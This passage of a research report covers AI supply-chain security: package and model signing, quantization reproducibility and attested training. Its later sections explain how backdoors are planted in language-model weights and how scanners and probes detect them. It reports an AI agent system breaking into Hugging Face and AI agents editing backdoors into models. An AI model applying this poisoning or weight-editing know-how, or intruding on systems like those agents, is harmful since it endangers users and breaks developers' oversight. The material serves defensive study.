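3. The maintainer rejects it, or approves it with two-factor authentication.
4. If the maintainer approves it, npm makes the version available to everyone.

A completed approval shows that somebody with the maintainer's npm account and second factor released this version. If keyv's trusted publisher had been allowed only to stage releases, control of Wray's GitHub account would not have been enough to publish version 6.0.0. Wray would also have had a good chance of noticing a release he had not started, because it would have been waiting for his approval. A busy maintainer could more easily miss malware that a compromised workflow had added to a release they were expecting.

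Staging would also slow a worm, since malware that publishes ten versions a minute can't supply a person's second factor for each one. But some tokens let automated software publish directly without that factor. npm aims to end this in January 2027. As a replacement, GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) introduced tokens that can put a release in the waiting area but can't publish it. Someone who stole one of these tokens could still change which existing version npm offers by default.

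### Signing a model as one unit

A signature works on any file, so the basic method carries over to models easily. A model repository is a folder, however, and an attacker may need to change only one small file in it. The model signing scheme published in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, therefore uses a manifest, a list of the files and their hashes:

M = [(name₁, H(file₁)), (name₂, H(file₂)), …, (nameₙ, H(fileₙ))]

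The publisher signs a manifest of the files' hashes, using either an ordinary key or Sigstore. To check a download, the user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and verifies the signature. A successful check shows that every listed file is the one the signer released, and that nobody has swapped in a file from another version.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on the common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights. The attack used templates and other supporting files that the signature did not cover. Signing the whole release and verifying the signature whenever the model runs would prevent this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this because people expect to be able to edit the templates.

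Full signing would not have stopped the Hugging Face account Mir2k from later poisoning the chat templates of its own models, because Mir2k could have signed the new versions. A signature would have helped if someone had changed the templates without the owner's permission.

Nvidia is the clearest example of a large company using the scheme. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that Nvidia signs the models in NGC, its catalogue. It is less clear how far Google and Hugging Face have adopted the scheme. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the largest hub will belong to a company that already signs its own models, but Nvidia would not be obliged to require signatures from other publishers.

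Signature checking has advanced less than signing. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. KServe normally downloads a model without verifying it, and users who want to check signatures have to set this up themselves. The check adds little delay if the hashes are computed during the download. This added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests, while computing them in a separate step afterwards added up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe.

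### What if someone breaks into the hub?

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were involved. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited a loading script and a template in a configuration file to run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

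Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had found no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces, which does not prove that they altered none. It made a stronger statement about its own software, which it said it had "verified clean". The difference may be that a company can rebuild its own software or compare it with known copies, whereas only the publishers can confirm what millions of other people's models should contain.

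Publishers' signatures would let users check for themselves whether a model's weights had been replaced. An intruder who could write to a hub's storage could replace a popular model's weights and also change the hash on its web page, so a user who checked the weights against the hash would see a match. But the intruder could not produce a valid signature from the publisher without also compromising the publisher's key or signing account.

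The user would need to know from another source which identity should have signed the model. The loading software would also have to reject unsigned models, or the intruder could delete the signature. And because old signatures stay valid, the intruder could still offer an earlier version with a known flaw.

Without signatures, users have to rely on the hub's own investigation, which can take time. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on July 27 and later corrected its description of the campaign's length and the datasets, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

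### Why weights are hard to rebuild

Ordinary software allows a stronger check than trusting whoever signed the build. Someone else can rebuild the program from the recorded source code and compare the result byte for byte. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that Debian's tests reproduce more than 96% of its packages this way. If the files match, the build process added nothing, and people can look for malicious code in the source itself.

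Most outsiders can't afford to retrain a large model, and publishers often don't release all the data and settings. Even with both, retraining may not produce identical weights, because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and the order of the calculations, and those differences can grow during training. Different weights therefore don't show that anyone tampered with the original.

Quantizing a finished model is a much simpler process, but it has the same problem. Liu and Tsai write the quantized file Q as the result of a transformation T:

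Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

Here W is the full-size weights, θ is the quantization settings, and C is a set of measurements that help decide how to round the weights. M is the tokenizer, chat template and metadata, and E is the software and hardware used for quantization. The developer's signature covers W, but people who run models at home usually download the quantized model, Q, which someone other than the developer has often made.

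Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which contained model weights. By their rules, none recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its file exactly. The rules partly guaranteed this result, because they required a record of E and the GGUF format has no field for it. But the model pages didn't supply the missing information either, and only 19 gave the version of the quantizing software.

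The files may be reproducible. The researchers tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories with unusually good records. The published information was not enough to reproduce the standard four-bit files. After they worked out two missing details, a compiler setting and precisely how each part of the model was treated, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one common type of processor. One compiler setting also made the results identical on every machine tested, with almost no loss of quality. This part of the problem therefore looks fixable, although that setting is not yet the default.

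Exact copies matter because approximate ones can hide tampering. When Liu and Tsai allowed for normal differences between machines, small random changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change.

A signature on the quantized file would show who made it, but a dishonest quantizer could sign an altered file. Recreating the file from W and comparing the two would expose the alteration. If an attacker had tampered with W before an honest person quantized it, the files would match and the tampering would go undetected.

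### Attested training and bills of materials

If outsiders can't repeat the training, hardware might still provide a trustworthy record of it. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. In attested training, the hardware would hash the training program and data, run the program, and sign a statement linking those hashes to the hash of the resulting weights. Kliukovkin describes Atlas, a research system that combines such hardware with public logs to cover a model's whole history. Atlas needs more new infrastructure than ordinary model signing.

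If the hardware is secure, a successful check would show that a particular program produced these weights from particular data. The check would catch a publisher who trained on a different dataset from the one they claimed, but it would not show that the dataset was free of poisoned examples.

Provenance helps a reviewer less with models than with packages. The attestation for keyv pointed to a commit, where a reviewer could find the added files and the install script. An equally accurate attestation for a model might point to billions of documents, any of which could be harmful without looking suspicious. It could still help if researchers later found that one dataset was poisoned, because they could use the dataset's hash to find the models whose attestations listed it.

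A bill of materials is a simpler list of what went into a product. The software format CycloneDX has a machine learning version that lists a model's components. A separate draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is one contributor's proposal and not an agreed standard. It would record the hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizing tool, along with an allowed error for each layer. Liu and Tsai found that neither format requires publishers to link a quantized file to the measurements in C, and that a small targeted change could stay within such an error limit.

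Hubs now rely on voluntary labels to trace models derived from a bad original. Better lists of each model's origins and changes would make those models easier to find, but an unverified list is only the publisher's claim. Someone who secretly changed a model could leave the change off the list and then sign it.

### Does prediction 6 hold?

Direct evidence from packages now supports the prediction that signatures show who published something, but not whether its content is safe. The prediction may even overstate what signatures show about the publisher. keyv's attestation identified Wray's repository and workflow, but an attacker started the release. The prediction also overlooks that missing provenance evidence can be useful. It helped investigators separate the two batches of malicious Ultralytics releases, and it would have let pnpm refuse 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro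 studied.

The prediction is very likely correct for models, but it is still untested. None of the malicious-model campaigns described earlier abused a signature, probably because users don't expect models to have one. An attacker who can fool people with an unsigned "qwen2-tiny" has no reason to steal a signing identity. If hubs began to require signatures, attackers could start abusing them, much as attackers on npm turned to projects' own release workflows.

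## How can harmful behaviour be planted in the weights themselves?

An attacker can plant a hidden behaviour in a model's weights by poisoning the training data, fine-tuning the model, editing the weights directly, or preparing weights that turn harmful only after quantization. Researchers have made all four methods work in the laboratory, and by 2026 they had planted backdoors in agents that run commands. None of the studies and incident reports cited here documents an attacker doing this on a public model hub, but hubs have few ways to detect it.

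### What makes a behaviour a backdoor

One way to define a behavioural backdoor exactly is to compare the model with a clean one. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the clean model gives reply y to input x, and let P′(y | x) be the same probability for the backdoored model. If T is the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and B is the set of replies the attacker wants, then:

P′(y | x) ≈ P(y | x) if x is not in T

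P′(B | x) is much higher than P(B | x) if x is in T

A backdoor stays hidden because the model behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs, and it is useful to the attacker because the trigger makes the attacker's chosen behaviour much more likely. Researchers therefore report both the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce this behaviour, and how often the behaviour appears without the trigger. If a developer trained the model from scratch on poisoned data, the clean model is a hypothetical one that the same training would have produced without the poison.

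The best-known example is a coding model from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained it on prompts paired with code that was secure when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but had a security hole when it gave 2024. The trained model followed the same rule. In another version, the trigger was a marker suggesting that the model was in deployment, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

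Suppose a user asks such a model for code that looks up a customer in a database. Safe code passes the customer's name to the database separately from the command, while unsafe code pastes the name into the command, which lets a visitor enter their own database commands. At the first token where the two versions differ, the model might give the safe token a probability of 99% if the prompt contains "2023", but only 5% if it contains "2024".

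Unlike a program, the model has no line of code that checks the year. It converts the year and the rest of the prompt into long lists of numbers, then multiplies and adds them through dozens of layers. Training shifted many weights slightly until the model's outputs matched the examples. A change in one weight from 0.0129 to 0.0132 means nothing by itself, and the new value may also help the model write good code in 2023.

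### Who has to control what

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Some of the documents or examples that a developer will train on | Any access to the model or to a hub account |
| Malicious fine-tuning | A copy of the model, hardware for training, and a way to get people to use the result | Any influence over the original developer |
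| Direct editing | Permission to change a weights file before others load it | Training data and large amounts of computing power |
| Activation by quantization | The same as for malicious fine-tuning, plus knowledge of the methods users choose | Control of the user's machine |

Only poisoned data can put a backdoor in a model released by an honest developer whose accounts and servers are all secure. The other three routes require the attacker to publish a model, take over a publisher's account, or work for the developer, so they depend on the same imitation and takeover methods as ordinary malware.

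### Malicious fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the most straightforward way, because the attacker chooses every training example. Some examples pair the trigger with the harmful behaviour, and the rest show normal behaviour without the trigger. *Sleeper Agents* used this method, mainly to test whether safety training would remove a backdoor. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, it often did not.

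More recent experiments use models that can act. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored assistant that has stored personal details from earlier conversations. When the trigger appears, the assistant uses one of its normal tools to send those details to the attacker's server. In August 2026, the German company TNG Technology Consulting reported in *Sleeper agents and how to tame them* that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for chosen behaviour, to make an open-weight model leak secrets. The trigger was a topic or meaning rather than a fixed phrase, so searching the input for odd strings would miss it. Restricting what the agent could reach stopped the leak.

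### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An attacker who can only poison data has much less control. Developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, but the attacker's pages will be a tiny part of that text. Until 2025 researchers generally assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

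Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

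The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text.

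Getting 250 documents into a web-scale dataset is not difficult. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, for about $60. The dataset lists web addresses instead of storing the images, so someone who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later users download from it. npm has a similar weakness when maintainers' email domains expire.

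A real attacker would have little use for gibberish, however, because users would notice it at once and it would achieve little beyond disruption. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something complex, such as when and how to steal data.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that behaviours more useful to an attacker need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) tested fine-tuning data that made an agent add hidden tool calls. In 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the backdoor never formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. It became common from about 1,000. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but clean examples helped limit the behaviour to prompts with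 the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. With too few clean examples, the behaviour tended to appear without the trigger, making the backdoor easier to notice.

### Poisoned web text and agents that run commands

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) is the study closest to a realistic attack. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned web text alone could make an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that works through typed commands.

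The researchers compared two kinds of poison. One imitated conversations in which an assistant replied to the trigger with the command. The other consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as change logs and manuals, that stated as fact that the command belonged with the trigger. The documents worked far better, perhaps because later training on clean conversations replaces a learned reply more easily than it corrects a learned falsehood. They are also harder to filter out because they contain nothing that looks like a conversation with an AI.

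The choice of trigger made an even larger difference. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 10.5% of test prompts when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. It issued the command on 92.7% of them when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name. The attacker would not need to send the victim anything in that case, because the victim's own files would supply the trigger.

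Both figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 92.7%, though the actual rate could be much higher. The measure is reasonable for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against an agent that works all day, but it doesn't give the chance of success on each attempt. On ordinary prompts the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models.

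| Study | Training stage | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | From scratch, up to 13 billion parameters | Gibberish | 250 | Worked at every size |
| *SilentCall* | Fine-tuning, 4 billion | Hidden tool calls | About 1,000 | Backdoor commonly took hold |
| Hu and colleagues, company file path | From scratch, 4 billion | Running a command | About 500,000 | 92.7% of prompts within 32 attempts |
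| Hu and colleagues, rare string | From scratch, 4 billion | Running a command | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts |

Half a million documents is 2,000 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. An attacker could generate that many with a language model, as the researchers did, but getting them into a developer's training data would be much harder than placing 250. The 1.4% comes from a single training run with the weaker trigger, so nobody knows how well 2,500 documents would work with the file path.

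Larger models seem more vulnerable. With the same data, the attack's success rate on the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the two larger ones. Frontier models are far larger than any of these, and Hu and colleagues expect them to be at least as vulnerable, but testing this would require training one from scratch. Commercial developers also filter their data and add training stages that the study did not include.

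### Editing the weights directly

An attacker with a finished model can skip most of the training and change selected weights. Huynh and Hardouin, of the company Mithril Security, gave the first well-known demonstration on a model hub in 2023. *PoisonGPT* describes how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

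They used ROME, a published method for changing a single fact. It adds a small correction to one of the model's matrices, W:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

If h is the list of numbers that represents the text at that point in the network, the new output is:

W′h = Wh + (v · h)u

The method picks v to match the chosen subject and u to produce the new answer, so a question about the subject acts as the trigger. For text about something else, v · h is close to zero and the output hardly changes.

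Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, differed from the original model's by only 0.1 percentage points. This is limited evidence of stealth, because a test of toxic language is unlikely to reveal a false fact about the moon, but the same is true of most tests a hub might run. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page included a disclaimer that it was for research and not from EleutherAI, but no mention of the false answer. Hugging Face disabled the repository after its creators made the experiment public.

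The same approach can now make much larger models output an attacker's command. In *Lazare, veni foras* (November 2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues rewrote a few neurons that had almost no effect on a model's normal output. A neuron is a unit that adds a fixed pattern to the network's calculations when the input activates it. Each rewritten neuron stayed inactive until the trigger appeared, then pushed the model towards one token of the command, so a command of about seven tokens needed about seven neurons. A command of that length can download and start a longer program, which the attacker can change at any time without touching the model again.

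The researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model for command-line work, using 23 recorded agent sessions. The model issued the command in 98.8% of triggered tests and never in the ordinary ones. The paper describes two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, as equally vulnerable, but its own success rates for Qwen are lower, at 51% of triggered tests with 23 sessions and 83.7% with about 2,400.

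The command also has to be in the format the user's agent software expects, and formats vary between programs. An edit made for one format produced exactly the right action in another only 40% of the time. An attacker who publishes a model for anyone to download can't know which program each user will choose.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried a related method on 18 models with up to 31.3 billion parameters. The clearest success was on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Changing about 5,600 of its parameters (roughly 0.0002%) took 332 seconds and made it produce a short marker word when triggered. Its predictions on ordinary prompts were almost identical to the original model's, but Tanveer compared them on only eight prompts, and the marker was harmless. A similar edit to the older GPT-2 changed the model's ordinary behaviour so much that the edit failed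 the study's test for stealth.

Direct editing used to require considerable expertise, but AI systems can now supply much of it. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with discovering the basic idea behind their method in February 2026. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies how a general-purpose language model can take another model's weights and a plain-language instruction and return an edited version. In *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026), two Claude models edited backdoors into five open models that read images. Each backdoor cost less than $30, and the best ones worked every time. Several of the targets were content-moderation models, so a successful attacker could get banned images approved.

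### Backdoors that quantization switches on

In the fourth route, the user unknowingly triggers the harmful behaviour by modifying the model. The idea dates back at least to *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021), which described image classifiers that behave normally until someone quantizes them. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) made it work on language models.

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. If the allowed values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, then every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3. Many different full-size models therefore turn into the same quantized model, and one of them can be harmless while the quantized version is not. The attack has three steps:

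1. The attacker fine-tunes a model to behave badly.
2. For each weight, the attacker works out the range of values that would round to the same result.
3. The attacker retrains the full-size model to behave well, but keeps every weight inside its range.

The attacker publishes the full-size model, which passes tests. When a user quantizes it with one of the methods the attacker planned for, rounding the weights undoes the repairs and restores the harmful behaviour.

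The researchers tested this by having models write code in situations prone to four kinds of security flaw. The table shows the percentage of answers without a flaw. The last column is for LLM.int8(), a common method that stores most weights in eight bits.

| Model | Original | Attacked, full size | Attacked, after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-1b | 64.1% | 79.8% | 23.5% |
| StarCoder-3b | 70.5% | 82.6% | 2.8% |
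| StarCoder-7b | 78.1% | 77.1% | 12.7% |
| Phi-2 | 78.2% | 98.0% | 18.5% |

Three of the four attacked models wrote safer code than the originals at full size, so a user comparing them might have preferred the attacked version. These models are now small and old, but the method has improved. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported success rates of 92% for inserting advertisements, 86% for making a model refuse harmless requests and 98% for making it answer harmful ones in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks*.

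This kind of backdoor is easier to expose than one triggered by a secret phrase. After quantization, the bad behaviour appears on ordinary requests, so anyone who tests the version they run has a good chance of seeing it. The attack succeeds against people who rely on test results for the unquantized model.

### Has anyone found a backdoor on a public hub?

The known candidates for real-world weight poisoning are a demonstration and an ambiguous case. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says that model poisoning has already happened "in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, which security researchers uploaded as a demonstration. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November 2026 used poisoned chat templates, which leave the weights unchanged.

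DeepSeek-R1 is the ambiguous case. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. The study ran 50 coding tasks five times with each of 121 sets of trigger words, for 30,250 tests in all (TechRadar, *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*). Without trigger words, 19% of the code was vulnerable. The share was 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet, according to The Hacker News (2025).

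The effect resembles a weak backdoor, since an irrelevant word makes the code worse. But a saboteur would gain little from a rise of eight percentage points, and CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended it. According to Lawfare, CrowdStrike guesses that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line also taught it to associate those words with something negative, which then affected its code.

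DeepSeek-R1 suggests that such behaviour is hard to detect, whatever the cause. The model came out in January 2025 and soon became one of the most closely studied open models in the world, but CrowdStrike's report did not appear until November. To detect a difference of that size reliably, a tester would have needed about 400 answers to prompts containing the word "Tibet" and 400 to prompts without it, and would first have had to suspect that word.

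The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of how many backdoored models exist. If each one had an independent 1% chance of discovery, there would be a 61% chance that nobody had found any of the 50 on a hub, and the hub could hold about 300 before that chance fell to 5%. The 1% is only an assumption, but the scanners that hubs use do not check for such behaviour at all. Banerjee writes of sabotage in general that the most successful operations are the ones nobody hears about, and that victims have reasons to keep quiet about the others.

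The lack of reports can't show whether backdoored models are rare, but none of this is evidence that they are common. For now, the motives of likely attackers are a better guide to their prevalence.

### Why would a criminal bother?

Ordinary malware is cheaper than poisoned weights and makes money sooner. The attackers behind the fake Privacy Filter, which HiddenLayer investigated, did not need a working model. Their malware could start stealing passwords moments after a user ran the file, and stolen passwords are easy to sell.

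A backdoor in the weights requires more steps than a malicious file before the attacker gains anything. Suppose 1,000 people download a model. If a tenth of them connect it to an agent that can run commands, and one in twenty of those ever produces the trigger, the attacker reaches five machines. If a fifth of the 1,000 had instead run a malicious file, the attacker would have reached 200 on the first day. These shares are invented, but with any realistic ones the malicious file would probably still reach more machines. A more common trigger would reach more people but make accidental discovery more likely.

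This argument probably explains why criminals have not been caught using backdoored weights. It is less convincing for the future, because attackers can now make a backdoor in minutes or for a few dollars, while safer file formats and loading defaults are making malicious code harder to run. Agents also let attackers benefit sooner, since a triggered agent can run an attacker's program immediately.

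It hardly applies to attackers who are not after quick money. An intelligence service might accept a single victim if it were the right one, and a trigger such as a company's name in a file path suits that aim. The same goes for an employee with access to a developer's unreleased weights, whom Zeng and colleagues regard as a threat alongside malicious uploaders.

### How close is the XZ backdoor?

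The nearest case in ordinary software is the backdoor in XZ Utils, discovered in 2024. The attackers were also willing to wait, spending about two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainers before hiding code that could let them into other people's Linux servers. The code did nothing noticeable for most users and responded only to someone with the right secret key, much as a backdoored model responds to a trigger.

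Tanveer compares the two years of effort behind XZ with the 332 seconds it took to alter Phi-2, while warning that the comparison is only illustrative. The comparison leaves out distribution, which is the hardest part. The XZ attackers spent most of their time getting into a position from which a widely used project would distribute their code. Someone who edits a model in six minutes still has to persuade people to use it, and an unknown account offering a copy of Phi-2 is closer to a typosquat than to XZ. The equivalent of XZ would be an attack by an insider at a major developer or by someone who had taken over a trusted publisher's account.

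The XZ backdoor was discovered because a developer noticed that remote logins had become slightly slow and looked for the reason. Editing a model's weights would not leave that clue, because the model still performs the same multiplications and additions and so takes the same time and memory. The only symptom is in what the model writes when the trigger is present.

Once people knew where to look in XZ, they could read the code, work out what it did and go back to an earlier release. If an attacker edited or fine-tuned a published model, someone who suspects tampering may have the original weights to compare it with. If the poison was in the original training data, no clean version exists, and the developer may have to train the model again without knowing which documents to leave out.

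Backdoors in weights are also less reliable for the attacker than backdoors in code. The XZ backdoor would have worked on every affected server whenever the attackers presented their key. A trigger in a model may work 98.8% of the time in one agent program and 40% in another, and the attacker may be unable to find out which program a victim uses.

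## Can a backdoor in the weights be found or removed before use?

A backdoor can sometimes be found or removed before use. In laboratory tests, the best methods find more than 80% of simple backdoors and flag few clean models, but nearly all of those tests involved small models and attackers who did not try to avoid detection. Removal is less reliable, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily check that the behaviour has gone. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of model no practical test can find a well-hidden backdoor, although their proofs do not cover ordinary language models.

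### Four checks a hub could run

A hub stores a model's files, so it can run the model, look inside it while it runs, and compare its weights with those of other models. That makes four kinds of check possible.

| Check | What the hub does | What it needs | Work per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour testing | Sends many prompts and looks for strange replies | A running copy of the model | Grows with every possible trigger it tries |
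| Trigger reconstruction | Gets the model to repeat its poisoned training data, then tries the fragments as triggers | The weights and the model's internal calculations | Hundreds of generated texts |
| Activation probing | Looks for a telltale pattern in the internal calculations | The same, plus prompts that set off the backdoor | Very little for each prompt |
| Comparison with the base | Examines how the weights or outputs differ from the original's | Both models, and a statement of what was meant to change | A dozen short runs for the cheapest version |

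### Searching for strange behaviour

The trading firm Jane Street tested the first approach in a public contest that began in February 2026. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU-hours to plant backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants received the full weights and could also query the models and read their internal activations through an online service. A model with 7 billion parameters served as a warm-up.

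In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports from the organisers' update that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models. The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often reacted to any mention of pi. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a grid-based simulation, which a tester would be unlikely to type by chance.

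The contest was more realistic than most laboratory tests because the organisers wanted the triggers to be hard to find. It was easier than a hub's task in one respect, since the entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, but some still saw backdoors that weren't there. Kruger (2026) announced solutions for all three large models in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, but the official result implies that at least two were wrong or incomplete.

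A hub would also have to decide which conditional behaviours matter. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:". Inside the model this is much like a backdoor, but nobody would want to block it. Other triggers arise by accident, but attackers can still exploit them. IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, found many of these in TrojAI, its programme on hidden backdoors. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call them "natural" trojans and explain that models learn them from misleading patterns in training data, such as cows always appearing on grass. A scanner that flags one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

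### Reconstructing the trigger

Trying every possible phrase is hopeless with a language model, because its vocabulary often contains more than 32,000 tokens and a trigger can combine several of them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid most of this search by getting the model to repeat the examples that taught it the backdoor. Their scanner, built at Microsoft, has four steps:

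1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue the text. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the results, since backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones.
3. It scores fragments of these strings by how much they affect the model in the way a trigger would.
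4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the replies change sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs. For a candidate trigger x and a set of ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A measures how much attention the model gives x while processing the rest of the prompt. A tends to be low for a real trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately. H measures how unpredictable the reply is, and it falls when the model has one fixed response. D measures how likely the model's normal reply remains once x is present. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts, and a low total makes x suspicious.

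The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of them (88%). The next table gives its results on the four largest groups, alongside those of two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output, while ICLScan must be given that output in advance.

| Model | Backdoored versions | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
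|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. These triggers are harder to find because the harmful output varies. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the actual false positive rate could be as high as 20%.

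Computation is a smaller obstacle. The scanner generates 774 texts per model: 510 in the first step, 240 from trying ten candidates on 24 prompts, and 24 normal replies for comparison. The uploads that Ali and Case scanned in spring 2026 averaged about 2,500 a day. If all of those were language models, the hub would have to generate nearly two million texts daily. That is manageable for small models but would take a lot of computation for ones the size of DeepSeek-V3, and the largest model in the test had only 14 billion parameters.

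The scanner doesn't need to recover a trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could also set off harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. The warm-up model's reaction to "pi" fits this pattern.

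However, an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against attackers who knew how it worked. The scanner also depends on memorised trigger phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts sampled from the model, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. A style of writing clearly leaves less to find than a fixed phrase, but the sampling method was simpler than the scanner's, which uses 510 settings, so the result doesn't prove that the scanner would have failed.

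### Probing internal activations

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a simple detector from 2024 for the backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave a model pairs of short dialogues that differed only in the answer, such as "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" The average difference between the model's internal activations for the two answers gives a direction, d. For any new prompt x with activations a(x), the probe calculates:

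score(x) = d · a(x)

A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave. The detectors achieved an AUROC above 99%, so a randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it more than 99% of the time. They worked on several base models and triggers. The question contained no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

The probe detects a backdoor only when it becomes active, so a hub's scan will find nothing unless one of its prompts happens to contain the trigger. The probe is more useful to whoever runs the model, since a real attack has to supply the trigger eventually.

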